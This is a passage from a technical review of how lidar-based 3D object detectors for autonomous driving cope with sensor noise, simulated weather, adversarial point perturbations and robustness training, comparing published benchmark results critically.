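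*Robo3D* casts doubt even on the KITTI ranking. Its "motion blur" test on KITTI adds Gaussian jitter of a similar size, and PointPillars made the most errors of the seven detectors, 1.6% more than the CenterPoint baseline, while PV-RCNN made 12.5% fewer than the baseline. In Dong and colleagues' test, PointPillars scored almost 10 points higher than PV-RCNN for cars under similar noise. It also scored higher for pedestrians and cyclists, so a different mix of classes is unlikely to explain the reversal. The two groups may have used different trained copies of the detectors or implemented the noise differently. Testing the candidates on the intended sensor's noise would be a better way to choose a detector than relying on either table.

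### Does the data representation matter?

*Robo3D* concludes that networks that work on points, voxels or both are more robust than those that project the scan onto an image. Its evidence comes mainly from networks that label every point, tested on SemanticKITTI (KITTI scans with a label for each point). Averaged over the eight corruptions, range-image networks had 103% to 165% as much error as the baseline, a voxel network called MinkUNet, while KPConv, a point network, had 99.5%.

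The results for individual corruptions are much less consistent. The table gives each network's errors as a percentage of MinkUNet's, so lower is better:

| Network | Representation | Jitter, SemanticKITTI | Jitter, nuScenes | Crosstalk, SemanticKITTI | Crosstalk, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CENet | Range image | 71 | 157 | 131 | 53 |
| FIDNet | Range image | 89 | 192 | 121 | 58 |
| PolarNet | View from above | 87 | 208 | 178 | 81 |
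| Cylinder3D | Cylindrical voxels | 71 | 218 | 106 | 76 |

Under jitter, all four networks beat MinkUNet on SemanticKITTI but did far worse than it on nuScenes. The pattern reversed under crosstalk. Because all four scores shifted in the same direction, much of the change may come from MinkUNet, whose own robustness could differ between the datasets. A score relative to a baseline can't distinguish a change in the network from a change in the baseline. The jitter was 20 to 40 cm, roughly ten times the range noise of a typical automotive lidar, so the table is poor evidence about ordinary sensor noise.

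*Robo3D* also varied the size of the voxels. Networks that label points coped better with jitter when the voxels were larger, perhaps because a point that shifts slightly is more likely to stay in the same voxel. They coped better with fog, snow and crosstalk when the voxels were smaller. Detectors did better with smaller voxels under every corruption. Smaller voxels probably let a detector place its boxes more precisely, and this seems to outweigh the greater chance that noise moves a point into another voxel.

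### How the loss grows

Li and colleagues published the losses at each severity level, which makes the shape of the curve visible. They added noise to each point's range and direction, which is closer to how a lidar measures than noise on x, y and z. These are the AP points lost for cars on KITTI, averaged over eight detectors:

| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
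| Gaussian noise | 1.7 | 4.4 | 8.8 | 13.7 | 19.7 |
| Uniform noise | 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 11.6 | 18.2 |
| Impulse noise | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| Random deletion of points | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Fog | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| Snow | 26.9 | 30.9 | 45.8 | 57.1 | 67.5 |

The levels mean different things in each row, so level 3 snow can't be assumed to be as severe as level 3 noise. In the Gaussian row, the loss starts small and grows by 4 to 6 points a level from the third level onwards. An average of 9.7 points would therefore not represent the loss for either a good sensor or a failing one.

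Of the eight detectors, VoTr-SSD and VoTr-TSD lost about 5 points to Gaussian noise, while the other six lost between 10 and 13. Both use attention, which lets the network combine information from voxels that are far apart, so they may depend less on the exact position of any one lidar point. Under snow, however, both lost more than 50 points, while SECOND lost 35.

Li and colleagues suggest that voxel detectors are more robust than point detectors because voxels average out local randomness. But they tested only one purely point-based detector, PointRCNN, and its average loss of 11.6 points was within the voxel detectors' range of 10.1 to 12.2. Dong and colleagues compared a different set of detectors and found no clear difference between the two types.

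Under Gaussian noise, the detectors often still recognised an object but put its box in the wrong place or gave it the wrong size. The share of predicted boxes that touched an object of the right class but overlapped it too little rose from 9.8% to 14.5%, while the share with the wrong class rose only from 0.4% to 1.2%.

### Shifts of less than 2 cm

SORBET, the framework that derives its noise from lidar manuals, produced much more alarming results. In the 2024 version of their paper, Pham and colleagues reported that shifting lidar points by at most 2 cm changed the number of detected obstacles by up to 17.5%. The revised 2025 conference version, renamed *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications*, instead emphasises that the number of detected obstacles fell by up to 23.5% and that the positions of the rest moved by up to 2.3 m. It also explains that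 the point shifts are drawn from the uniform, Gaussian and Laplacian distributions, which the first version left unclear.

The two percentages describe different changes to the scans. The 2024 results show this detector by detector:

| Detector | Uniform shifts across the scan | Gaussian shifts across the scan | 60% of each object's points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 9.6% | 6.1% | 20.8% |
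| PointRCNN | 17.5% | 13.9% | 23.5% |
| Voxel RCNN | 4.9% | 6.4% | 15.0% |
| Apollo 5.5 | 6.5% | 6.4% | 20.1% |
| TED | 0.0% | 3.0% | 9.8% |

Apollo is a self-driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. TED, from 2023, is the newest detector in the table and the least affected. But TED and Voxel RCNN detect only cars, which makes their task easier.

Noise of 2 cm changed the status of 17.5% of obstacles, yet Li and colleagues found a loss of only about half an AP point at their lightest level of uniform noise. The matching threshold is a likely reason for the difference. A car counts as detected only if its box overlaps the real object by at least 70%, and Pham and colleagues found an average overlap of only 70% to 80% before they added any noise. If the box for a 4.73 m car is slightly too far forward and overlaps it by 71%, the car stops counting when the box moves another 3 cm forward.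 Small shifts can therefore change the status of many objects near the threshold. Noise can also push some boxes above the threshold, which would reduce the effect on AP. The 17.5% is better read as a measure of how unstable the detections are than as the share of cars the vehicle would stop detecting.

Some of the SORBET results need a control that compares two runs on the same unaltered scans. PointRCNN's output varied by four to seven obstacles between runs on identical scans. Apollo's boxes moved by more than 10 cm for 12.5% of obstacles when SORBET removed one point in 10,000, and for 13% to 16% under the range shifts. If Apollo's output also varies between runs, much of that movement may not be due to the noise.

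According to the abstracts of both versions, removing two points can reduce detection performance. In the 2024 table, removing one point in 10,000 from the obstacles had no effect on three of the five detectors, but changed 0.1% of PointRCNN's detections and 2.5% of Apollo's.

### Noise compared with weather and lost views

Range noise is far from the worst corruption in these benchmarks. The table gives Dong and colleagues' scores for two lidar-only detectors:

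| Corruption | SECOND, cars (KITTI) | SECOND, pedestrians (KITTI) | CenterPoint, ten classes (nuScenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 51.1 | 59.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 64.9 | 24.8 | 45.8 |
| 6–30% of points deleted | 80.2 | 50.7 | 58.6 |
| Snow | 52.3 | 49.7 | 55.9 |
| Rain | 52.6 | 50.3 | 56.1 |
| Fog | 74.1 | 3.1 | 43.8 |
| Lost field of view | not tested | not tested | 20.8 |
| Error in the vehicle's own position | not tested | not tested | 11.0 |

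Deleting points at random barely reduces accuracy, but the effect depends on where the points are removed. When Dong and colleagues removed 30% to 70% of the points in a patch on each object, SECOND's AP for pedestrians fell to 21.

The scores for simulated weather may be unreliable. Simulated rain and snow lowered SECOND's score by about 29 points for cars but less than 2 for pedestrians, which are smaller and should be easier to miss. For each of the six lidar-only detectors on KITTI, the car scores in rain and snow differ by at most 1.1 points. Dong and colleagues simulated both with the same program, LISA. Li and colleagues also used LISA, and their simulated rain lowered scores by the same amount at every level, so the program's handling of KITTI's intensity values may cause much of the loss. Dong and colleagues used a different program to simulate snow on nuScenes, where it appears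 to have almost no effect. They suggest that training on nuScenes' rainy recordings made the detectors more robust to bad weather, but the change of program could also explain the smaller effect of snow.

The fog results are even stranger. PointPillars averaged an AP of 0.05 for pedestrians over the five fog levels, so it can't have scored more than 0.25 at any of them. The lightest level corresponds to a visibility of 600 m, at which a lidar should easily detect a pedestrian 20 m away. An error in the simulation seems more likely than the detector failing in such light fog.

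Lost field of view is easier to interpret, because the detector mostly misses objects that the lidar no longer covers. The corruption removes everything outside a forward sector, which narrows from 210 to 90 degrees. On average, 42% of the full circle remains and CenterPoint keeps 35% of its score.

Detectors lose the most accuracy when the points in a scan share an error. A moving vehicle uses its estimated position and heading to correct its lidar scans. Dong and colleagues added noise to that estimate, with a strength of 0.02 to 0.10 for the rotation matrix, and CenterPoint lost 81% of its score. Changing one entry of the matrix by 0.10 shifts a point 50 m away by 5 m, which is more than nuScenes' loosest matching distance of 4 m. Even a detector that recognised every object perfectly would fail this test, because the points are in the wrong place.

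### When cameras help

A camera gives a detector a second source of information about an object's outline and class, and lidar noise doesn't affect it. The benefit depends on the camera images staying clean and on the two sensors staying aligned. The table compares a lidar-only detector with a fusion detector, which combines lidar and cameras, on each dataset:

| Condition | PV-RCNN (lidar), KITTI | Focals Conv (fusion), KITTI | CenterPoint (lidar), nuScenes | BEVFusion (fusion), nuScenes |
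|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.4 | 85.9 | 59.3 | 68.5 |
| Gaussian noise, lidar | 65.1 | 82.1 | 45.8 | 60.6 |
| Gaussian noise, camera | unaffected | 81.0 | unaffected | 64.4 |
| Snow, both sensors | 52.4 | 34.8 | 55.9 | 62.8 |
| Fog, both sensors | 79.5 | 44.6 | 43.8 | 54.1 |
| Lost lidar field of view | not tested | not tested | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| Sensors misaligned | not applicable | 43.0 | not applicable | 68.4 |

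Focals Conv, which uses both lidar and camera, is 17 points ahead of PV-RCNN when only the lidar is noisy but 35 points behind in fog, which degrades both sensors. It also did worse than lidar-only detectors when Dong and colleagues added noise to the lidar and camera at the same time. On nuScenes, however, BEVFusion keeps its lead in snow and fog.

These detectors are different networks, so their results can't isolate the effect of the camera. EPNet also uses a camera, and it lost 26% of its AP to lidar noise, as much as the worst lidar-only detectors. On the Waymo data, the fusion detector TransFusion lost 39% to Gaussian noise, while PointPillars, which uses only lidar, lost 12%. A fairer test would compare two versions of the same network, one trained with images and one without.

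Fusion detectors also differ in how much they rely on each sensor. Noise in the camera images lowered FUTR3D's score by 12.9% on average and TransFusion's by only 2.5%. When an error in the vehicle's position estimate distorted the lidar points, FUTR3D still scored 31.9, while TransFusion fell to 9.0, below the lidar-only CenterPoint. BEVFusion also relies on lidar. It kept only 40% of its score when the lidar covered just part of the surroundings, even though the nuScenes cameras cover all 360 degrees.

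Misalignment roughly halved the score of Focals Conv on KITTI but left BEVFusion's almost unchanged, although the benchmark lists the same misalignment settings for the datasets used to test them. At the highest level, the rotation error is several degrees, which should pair many lidar points with the wrong part of the image. BEVFusion might be exceptionally tolerant of misalignment, or the altered calibration might not have reached the part of the network that uses it. BEVFusion's score did fall, to 49.0, when one sensor kept supplying an old frame.

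Other researchers have built tools for testing such combinations. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2023) simulates noisy cases collected from real vehicles. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) corrupts the lidar and camera data in nuScenes at several severity levels.

### Newer detectors and real bad weather

In *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*, the 2026 paper that uses the same benchmark, the highest clean scores are 88.1 AP on KITTI and 70.5 mAP on nuScenes, only about two points above the best detectors in Dong and colleagues' tests. *Robo3D* found that detectors with higher clean scores on nuScenes tended to lose a larger share of their accuracy under corruption.

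The newer comparisons also share the benchmark's weaknesses. The 2026 paper averages its results over the five severity levels, so it doesn't show how much noise a detector can take before it fails. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) averages in the same way and tests only rain, fog and strong sunlight on KITTI. The benchmark simulates sunlight's effect on lidar only by displacing a few points at random, and its KITTI rain and fog have the problems described above. A method could therefore raise these scores by correcting artifacts of the simulation, without detecting objects any better in real rain.

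Real recordings avoid that problem, but they can differ in more than light or weather. Dong and colleagues compared day and night scenes in nuScenes. CenterPoint, which uses only lidar, scored 56.7 by day and 31.0 at night. Darkness should hardly affect a lidar, which supplies its own light, so the night recordings presumably contain different streets, traffic and classes of object. Such differences could also hide or exaggerate the effect of real rain. The three fusion detectors scored 0.4 to 2.1 points higher on rainy recordings than on sunny ones.

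## Searching for the most damaging noise of a given size

PointPillars kept 95% of its AP for cars on KITTI in Dong and colleagues' test, which added random Gaussian noise of 2 to 10 cm. In *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2022), Zhang, Hou and Yuan instead searched for the most damaging way to move each point by up to 10 cm. PointPillars then kept 7% of its mAP for cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Researchers call such a search an adversarial attack, even when they are studying safety with no attacker in mind.

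### Why random draws miss the worst case

Suppose a detector reports a car whenever a score is above zero. The car has 900 lidar points and scores 1.5 on the clean scan. Moving any one point 1 cm along its ray changes the score by 0.01, up or down depending on the direction.

If every point moves 1 cm in its harmful direction, the score falls by 900 × 0.01 = 9 and the detector misses the car. Even 0.17 cm per point would be enough. If each point instead moves 1 cm nearer or farther at random, most of the changes cancel, and the total change in score has a standard deviation of √900 × 0.01 = 0.3. Hiding the car would take a fall of five standard deviations, which random noise produces about once in 3.5 million draws.

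For an object with n lidar points, shifts that all push a linear score in the same direction change it in proportion to n, while random shifts change it in proportion to √n. The worst case is therefore 30 times as bad as typical random noise for an object with 900 points, but only 3.5 times for one with 12. Random tests come closest to the worst case on distant objects, which have few points.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved the square-root rule for linear classifiers. Real networks aren't linear, but Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the rule in a weaker form to networks whose decision boundary curves only slightly. The decision boundary is the surface in the space of inputs where the label changes.

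The chance of hitting a harmful direction also shrinks very quickly as the number of coordinates d grows. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, consider an input at a distance ε from a flat boundary. If random changes have a total size of up to δ, the chance that one of them crosses the boundary is at most

½ × (1 − ε²/δ²)^(d/2)

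A random change up to five times as large as the smallest harmful one has at most about a 1 in 900 chance of being harmful for an object with 100 points (300 coordinates). For an object with 300 points, the chance is at most 1 in 190 million.

Sutton and colleagues saw the same thing in experiments on small photographs. A search found changes that altered the labels of about 90% of the test images. They then applied 2,000 random changes to each of those images, up to five times as large as the change the search had found. Only 2.6% of the images changed label even once.

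Random tests still give some information about the worst case. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) again assumes a flat boundary. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ causes errors in 1% of draws, the nearest error is then 2.33σ away, and the image classifiers tested in the paper came close to this prediction. By the same formula, for a car with 100 equally important points and 2 cm of range noise, a 1% miss rate implies that a harmful pattern needs to move each point by only 0.47 cm. A thousand draws without a miss would raise that distance only to about 0.55 cm.

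### The Hi-ALPS ladder

Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari wanted to know how much planning it takes to make a detector fail. Their graded series of tests, Hi-ALPS, uses no information from inside the detector. It relies on the rule of thumb that an object's outer points matter most because they define its outline.

| Level | Change to the points on each object |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Random points move in random directions |
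| 2 | Random points move towards the object's centre |
| 3 | The outermost points move towards the centre |
| 4 | Points appear or disappear at random places |
| 5 | Points appear or disappear at the outer edge |

A sixth level represents searches tailored to one detector, which the researchers didn't run. They tested six detectors on KITTI, changing a quarter or half of the points on every object that the detector had found. With half of the points changed, level 1 made little difference. The detectors kept about 75% of their mAP at level 2 and less than half at level 5. With a quarter changed, the decline was less regular, and three detectors did better at level 5 than at level 4.

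The drop between levels 1 and 2 may not be due to direction alone, because the size of the shifts also changes. At level 1, a point could move by at most 1% of the box's diagonal, or about 5 cm for a car. At level 2, it could move as far as the centre of the box, which is more than 2 m from a car's bumper. An extra level with shifts as long as those at level 2, but in random directions, would have separated the two effects. Hi-ALPS is therefore good evidence that detectors tolerate small random shifts, but weaker evidence about how much harm comes from structure alone.

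### Searches that use the detector's own gradient

A more powerful search uses the network's gradient, which indicates how a small movement of each point would change the detector's error. The program moves the points a little in the harmful direction, recalculates the gradient and repeats, while keeping every point within the size limit. Zhang and colleagues did this with eight detectors. In a separate test, they used the gradient to choose 2% of the points for removal. The table gives the share of clean mAP that each detector kept on KITTI:

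| Detector | Points moved by up to 10 cm | 2% of points removed |
|---|---|---|
| Voxel-RCNN | 80% | 65% |
| Part-A² | 75% | 65% |
| SECOND | 71% | 68% |
| PDV | 62% | 48% |
| PV-RCNN | 50% | 63% |
| 3DSSD | 19% | 58% |
| PointRCNN | 14% | 68% |
| PointPillars | 7% | 65% |

The effect of choosing which points to change is clearest when the points are removed. When Dong and colleagues deleted 6% to 30% of the points at random, SECOND lost less than 2% of its AP for cars and for pedestrians. Removing a well-chosen 2% of the points reduced its mAP by about a third.

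The high scores in the first column are weak evidence of robustness, because the search works badly on voxel detectors. Moving a point can put it in a different voxel, and the gradient doesn't account for that. Zhang and colleagues' first attempt on SECOND, with shifts of up to 7 cm, raised its mAP by 3%. They got the 71% in the table only after reversing the direction of the shifts. Shifts designed to fool PointRCNN reduced SECOND's score to 50%, so its worst case is at least that bad.

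A newer test gave similar results for shifts. Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2026), in *LiDAR-SHIELD*, report that with shifts of up to 10 cm, SECOND kept 65% of its mAP on KITTI and PointPillars kept 11%. With shifts of up to 5 cm, SECOND kept 91% and PointPillars kept 33%.

### The Wuppertal study

Chandorkar and colleagues at the University of Wuppertal asked whether newer detectors resist such searches better. They compared two pillar detectors, PointPillars and the newer PillarNeSt, and two voxel detectors, CenterPoint and the newer FocalFormer3D, on nuScenes and Waymo. Four of their five searches used information from inside the network to shift, add or remove points or to disturb the network's internal features. The fifth used only the detector's output.

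The table gives the share of AP lost on nuScenes. In each cell, the first number is for cars and the second is for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists combined.

| Detector | Clean mAP | Points shifted | Points added | Points removed | Features disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars (older) | 35.9 | 10% / 24% | 85% / 37% | 26% / 18% | 9% / 26% |
| PillarNeSt (newer) | 66.9 | 20% / 39% | 32% / 55% | 25% / 41% | 8% / 19% |
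| CenterPoint (older) | 58.0 | 66% / 86% | 4% / 22% | 15% / 32% | 17% / 42% |
| FocalFormer3D (newer) | 70.5 | 39% / 82% | 8% / 32% | 21% / 35% | 18% / 30% |

The detectors did worse on people outside cars in 14 of the 16 comparisons, and both exceptions involve PointPillars. The search that used only the detector's output had almost no effect, with losses of at most 2.6% on nuScenes.

The newer detectors were not clearly more robust. Averaged over the four searches in the table, PillarNeSt lost a smaller share of its accuracy than PointPillars on cars (21% against 32%) but a larger share on the vulnerable group (39% against 26%). FocalFormer3D was slightly better than CenterPoint on cars and no better on the vulnerable group, where both lost about 45%. In *ECCV 2026 Paper Acceptance* (2026), the research group at Bergische Universität Wuppertal sums up recent designs as "about as vulnerable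 as their predecessors". That seems fair for the share of accuracy lost, but PillarNeSt starts with almost twice the mAP of PointPillars, so it may still find more pedestrians under attack. Two newer detectors are also a small sample, and the researchers had to train some of the models themselves, perhaps with settings that weren't ideal.

*ATLAS* (2026), a Waymo benchmark that simulates an attacker adding or removing lidar points, found similarly mixed results. Detectors that scored better on clean data partly recovered from removed points but were often more vulnerable to added ones.

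Chandorkar and colleagues found that objects within 20 m of the sensor were about as vulnerable to shifted points as distant ones. This fits the linear example, since nearby objects return more points for a search to shift. Some boxes that still counted as correct pointed the wrong way, which could lead a vehicle's planning software to misjudge where a detected car was heading.

The Wuppertal ranking contradicts the one from KITTI. Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that voxel detectors are more vulnerable to shifted points than pillar detectors. The gap was even wider on Waymo: the voxel detectors lost 91% and 88% of their AP for cars, and the pillar detectors lost 19% and 9%. But two other studies, by Zhang and colleagues and by Gkillas and colleagues, found PointPillars, a pillar detector, far more vulnerable than SECOND, a voxel detector. The studies used different datasets and searches,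 and the Wuppertal search specifically targeted the detector's confidence in its boxes. A ranking from one search is therefore not enough to establish which design is more robust.

### Do such patterns occur on the road?

One argument is that these results overstate the risk because real sensor noise isn't chosen to do the most damage. On a car with hundreds of points, independent range errors would almost never line up with the harmful direction. *How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar objection to an attack that keeps removing the most important points from a vehicle, calling such aggressive changes "not likely to occur in the real world".

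Others reply that real errors aren't independent. Zhang and colleagues point to distortion from the vehicle's movement, dark surfaces, dirt on the sensor and interference from other lidars, all of which can affect neighbouring points together. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari give the example of a passing leaf that hides half a car, much like the removals at level 5.

Real sensor errors are structured, but structure alone doesn't make an error harmful. A 2 cm range error shared by every point on a car is highly structured, yet it should hardly affect detection. To do serious damage, a real error has to resemble a pattern to which the detector is sensitive. Fawzi and colleagues' mathematics gives a rough idea of how much larger an error must be to do the same damage as the unrestricted worst case. If errors can vary in only 1% of the possible directions, chosen at random, the most harmful one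 has to be about ten times as large. For 1,200 points with three coordinates each, an error in a single random direction has to be about 60 times as large. Structure therefore narrows the gap considerably but doesn't close it. Real errors don't come from randomly chosen directions, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

A better argument for worst-case searches is that they expose what a detector relies on. PointPillars describes each point partly by its distance from the centre of its pillar and from the average position of the points there. When Zhang and colleagues removed both distances from the network's input, it kept 64% of its mAP under 10 cm shifts instead of 7%. Changing the width of the pillars made little difference. PDV, which uses the number of points in a box to estimate its confidence, degraded most when points disappeared. Engineers can act on findings like these without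 knowing how often the harmful pattern occurs.

As a compromise between the two positions, Delecki and colleagues search for the most *probable* failure. In their first example, each point on a car has a 10% chance of disappearing, so every additional missing point makes a particular pattern nine times less likely. They found that removing 15 points at one moment turned the car's detected heading by almost 180 degrees, and the software then predicted that the car would drive the opposite way. The more aggressive attack removed 112 points.

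They then ran the search on 123 clear-weather nuScenes scenes with simulated rain, looking for failures in which the software lost track of a vehicle, misplaced it by more than 2 m, or badly mispredicted its path. In rain of 20 to 40 mm per hour, the search found a failure in 51% of scenes, while the same number of random draws found one in 25%. In rain of 5 to 15 mm per hour, the figures were 32% and 22%. These failures are more relevant to driving than those from an unrestricted search, if the rain model's probabilities are roughly right.

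### What each result is evidence for

If the noise model is realistic, a random sweep estimates how often a detector fails. Even then, a thousand draws without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

A successful search proves that a failure exists within the size limit, but doesn't show how often it occurs. How relevant the failure is to ordinary sensor noise depends on how the search is allowed to move points. Zhang et al. and Gkillas et al. let points move in any direction. To test range noise, a tester should restrict the search to shifts along the laser ray and base the size limit on the sensor's measured errors. If the detector still fails, the tester can add a little random noise to the harmful pattern to see whether the failure depends on an exact arrangement of points or occurs across a wider range of errors.

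An unsuccessful search for harmful noise is weak evidence of safety, as SECOND's apparent improvement under attack shows. Running several searches and testing patterns designed for other detectors strengthens the evidence, but only a certificate can rule out every harmful pattern in a defined set.

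## Training on noise and testing whether the gain carries over

Engineers usually try to make a detector more robust by training it on noisy scans or filtering out bad points before detection. In the studies below, training on simulated noise raised AP for cars by 3 to 22 points on scans with the same kind of simulated noise, but by only 0.5 to 5 points on scans from real fog and snow.

### Adding noise to the training scans

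The simplest remedy is to alter some of the training scans and keep their labelled boxes. Training takes longer, but the finished detector runs at the same speed. It may lose accuracy on clean scans, because the same network now has to fit altered ones too.

In *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Han, Shen and colleagues (2026) paired every clean training scan with a copy corrupted in one of six ways: fewer points, extra points, Gaussian noise, scattered background points, rain or snow. They ran seven existing detectors on each pair, measured how much the corruption changed the output, and trained on the least affected pairs first. They also made the network narrower and limited how many points or voxels it processes.

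Averaged over two datasets, two detectors and three classes, AP under corruption rose by 4.0 points. The time per scan fell by 14% and peak memory by 38%. Han and colleagues also retrained the full-size detectors on the same mix of scans, without the special order, which helps to show where the gain comes from. These are the results for cars on KITTI:

| Detector and training | Clean AP | AP under corruption | Time per scan | Peak memory |
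|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN, original | 80.7 | 61.0 | 48.0 ms | 408 MB |
| PointRCNN, plain retraining | 80.0 | 64.7 | 46.9 ms | 408 MB |
| PointRCNN, full method | 80.0 | 64.4 | 38.5 ms | 188 MB |
| SECOND, original | 81.6 | 62.2 | 12.7 ms | 292 MB |
| SECOND, plain retraining | 78.0 | 67.8 | 12.7 ms | 292 MB |
| SECOND, full method | 79.1 | 67.1 | 11.8 ms | 226 MB |

Plain retraining did slightly better under corruption than the full method, so the corrupted scans alone are enough to explain the gain in accuracy. Sorting the scans may also help, since a full-size PointRCNN scored 67.1 under corruption with the sorted scans and 64.9 with the same scans in random order. The smaller network apparently loses about as much accuracy as the sorting adds.

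The loss of clean accuracy varied a lot. SECOND's clean AP for pedestrians on KITTI fell from 51.2 to 45.0, while its AP under corruption rose by 0.8 points. The benefit also depended on distance. On ONCE, the second driving dataset, PointRCNN gained 15 points for cars within 30 m but nothing beyond 50 m, where there may be too few lidar points left to recognise a car. PointRCNN still took 500 ms per scan on a desktop graphics card, down from 669 ms. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) sets the limit for real-time operation at 100 ms for a lidar that turns ten times a second.

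Pham and colleagues tried a much milder version with SORBET. They retrained four detectors on a set in which 67% of the scans had uniform shifts of up to 2 cm. They report that the share of detections altered by such shifts fell by 6.7% for PointPillars, 0.8% for PointRCNN and 10.6% for Voxel RCNN. These are presumably relative reductions, because the shifts altered only 4.9% of Voxel RCNN's detections before retraining. If so, its share fell to about 4.4%, and PointRCNN's from 17.5% to 17.4%. The mAP for cars rose or fell by at most half a point. Pham and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and it gives little reason to expect much from this kind of retraining.

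### Worst cases and rising noise

Random noise rarely hits a detector's weak points, so some researchers train on noise chosen to do damage. If θ stands for the network's weights, x for a scan and η for an allowed change to its points, the aim is to

minimise over θ: the average over all scans of [ the maximum over η of loss(θ, x + η) ]

The loss measures the detector's error. Each training round first searches for the change to the input that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. A search with ten gradient steps makes training take roughly eleven times as much computation. Starting with strong noise can prevent the network from learning anything useful, so researchers often increase the noise in stages, called a curriculum.

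In *INTACT*, Darabi, Kumar and colleagues (2025) combine the two ideas. They first train a "teacher" network on many small classification tasks with different noise, and use its gradients to find the points that matter most to its predictions. They then train the network they intend to use, the "student", while removing those points or shifting them in harmful directions. Early in training, they alter up to 90% of the points slightly. Later, they alter about 50% of them more strongly.

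The table gives their AP for cars on KITTI. The noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, presumably in metres.

| Detector | Ordinary training, clean scans | Ordinary training, noisy scans | Staged worst-case training, noisy scans | Full INTACT, noisy scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 77.3 | 50.9 | 67.2 | 73.0 |
| SECOND | 78.6 | 57.3 | 68.7 | 76.5 |
| CenterFormer | 75.0 | 55.8 | 70.2 | 77.1 |
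| TED | 78.1 | 56.7 | 71.7 | 78.6 |

These gains are far larger than those of Han and colleagues, but they are hard to interpret. CenterFormer and TED score higher on noisy scans after INTACT than they originally did on clean ones. The retrained detectors may simply be better in general, or they may have lost accuracy on clean scans. Either is possible because Darabi and colleagues report no clean scores for them. Darabi and colleagues also don't compare INTACT with plain training on random noise. Since plain retraining matched the full method in Han and colleagues' experiment, it might account for much of the gain here too.

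Some of the published figures are also wrong. The abstract reports that tracking accuracy on KITTI improved by 9.6% when half the points were missing and by 12.4% under Gaussian noise. But the scores printed beside those percentages rise from 64.1 to 75.1 and from 52.5 to 73.7, which are gains of 11.0 and 21.2 points, or 17% and 40% in relative terms. The text also reports that SECOND's score for detecting buses in noise rose from 38.6 to 69.8, but the table shows a rise from 23.4 to 38.6.

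The scores 57.3, 42.1 and 20.7 also appear twice, once for SECOND under noise on KITTI and once for PointPillars with missing points on another dataset. One set is probably a copying error. The KITTI set looks more suspicious because it puts SECOND's AP for cyclists at 20.7 under noise, while the other three detectors score between 50 and 52. INTACT's apparent gain of 45 points for SECOND on cyclists is therefore best ignored, and SECOND's noisy score for cars in the table above may be wrong too.

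### Making features insensitive to point density

*Robo3D* proposes a training method for handling missing points. It uses two copies of a trained network, giving one the full scan and the other the same scan with 40% or 60% of its points removed at random. Two terms added to the usual training loss penalise disagreement between the copies. One compares their outputs on the points that both received. The other fills in the second copy's output at the missing points and compares it with the first copy's output there. *Robo3D* also varies the voxel size at random during training so that the network doesn't depend on exactly where the voxel borders fall.

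*Robo3D* tested this on networks that label every point, not on detectors. Clean accuracy here is the average overlap between predicted and true labels. A lower mean corruption error (mCE) is better.

| Training | mCE | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flips, scaling and rotation | 100.0 | 62.8 |
| Same, with varied voxel size | 97.4 | 62.9 |
| Same, with varied voxel size and masking | 96.1 | 62.7 |
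| Mixing of different scenes | 86.0 | 69.2 |
| Same, with varied voxel size | 84.5 | 68.2 |
| Same, with varied voxel size and masking | 83.2 | 68.1 |

The new method modestly improves robustness but slightly lowers accuracy on clean scans. Scene mixing, an existing technique that combines regions from different scans without keeping the layout realistic, improves robustness far more and also raises clean accuracy. It doesn't imitate any of the eight test corruptions, so the gain can't come from training on similar ones.

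Not every such augmentation works. Li and colleagues tested one that divides each labelled object into parts and alters the parts separately. Across their 25 corruptions of KITTI, it reduced the average loss of AP for cars only from 11.0 to 10.9 points. It reduced the loss by about a point under Gaussian noise on the objects themselves, but increased it by a point in simulated rain.

### Filtering points before detection

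A filter leaves the detector unchanged but adds some processing to every scan. Li and colleagues' outlier filter relies on solid objects producing dense clusters of points, but distant objects produce sparse ones. It compares each point with a group of 50, but a car at 100 m may have only a dozen points, so the group has to include points that aren't on the car.

This filter increased the average loss for cars but slightly reduced the loss for pedestrians, by 0.1 points on its own and by 1.2 points when combined with the part-by-part augmentation. Li and colleagues filtered only the test scans, and a detector trained on filtered scans might have performed better.

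Results in real snow are also discouraging. Hahner and colleagues' snowfall study tested DROR, a snow filter that allows wider gaps between points at longer range. Averaged over seven detectors, the filter lowered AP for cars from 36.9 to 35.9 in heavy snow and from 42.8 to 39.3 in clear weather. They explain that it also removes valid points. For PV-RCNN in clear weather, it reduced AP by 6% within 30 m and by 10% beyond 50 m.

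A more selective filter did better in fog. In their fog study, Hahner and colleagues kept only points that appeared in both the strongest and the last echoes, because a point missing from either set is probably an echo from the fog. The filter raised AP for cars in dense fog by 0.2 to 0.6 points for all five detectors and changed clear-weather AP by less than 0.2. It requires a sensor that reports both echoes, and many public datasets don't include both.

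### Learning the generator

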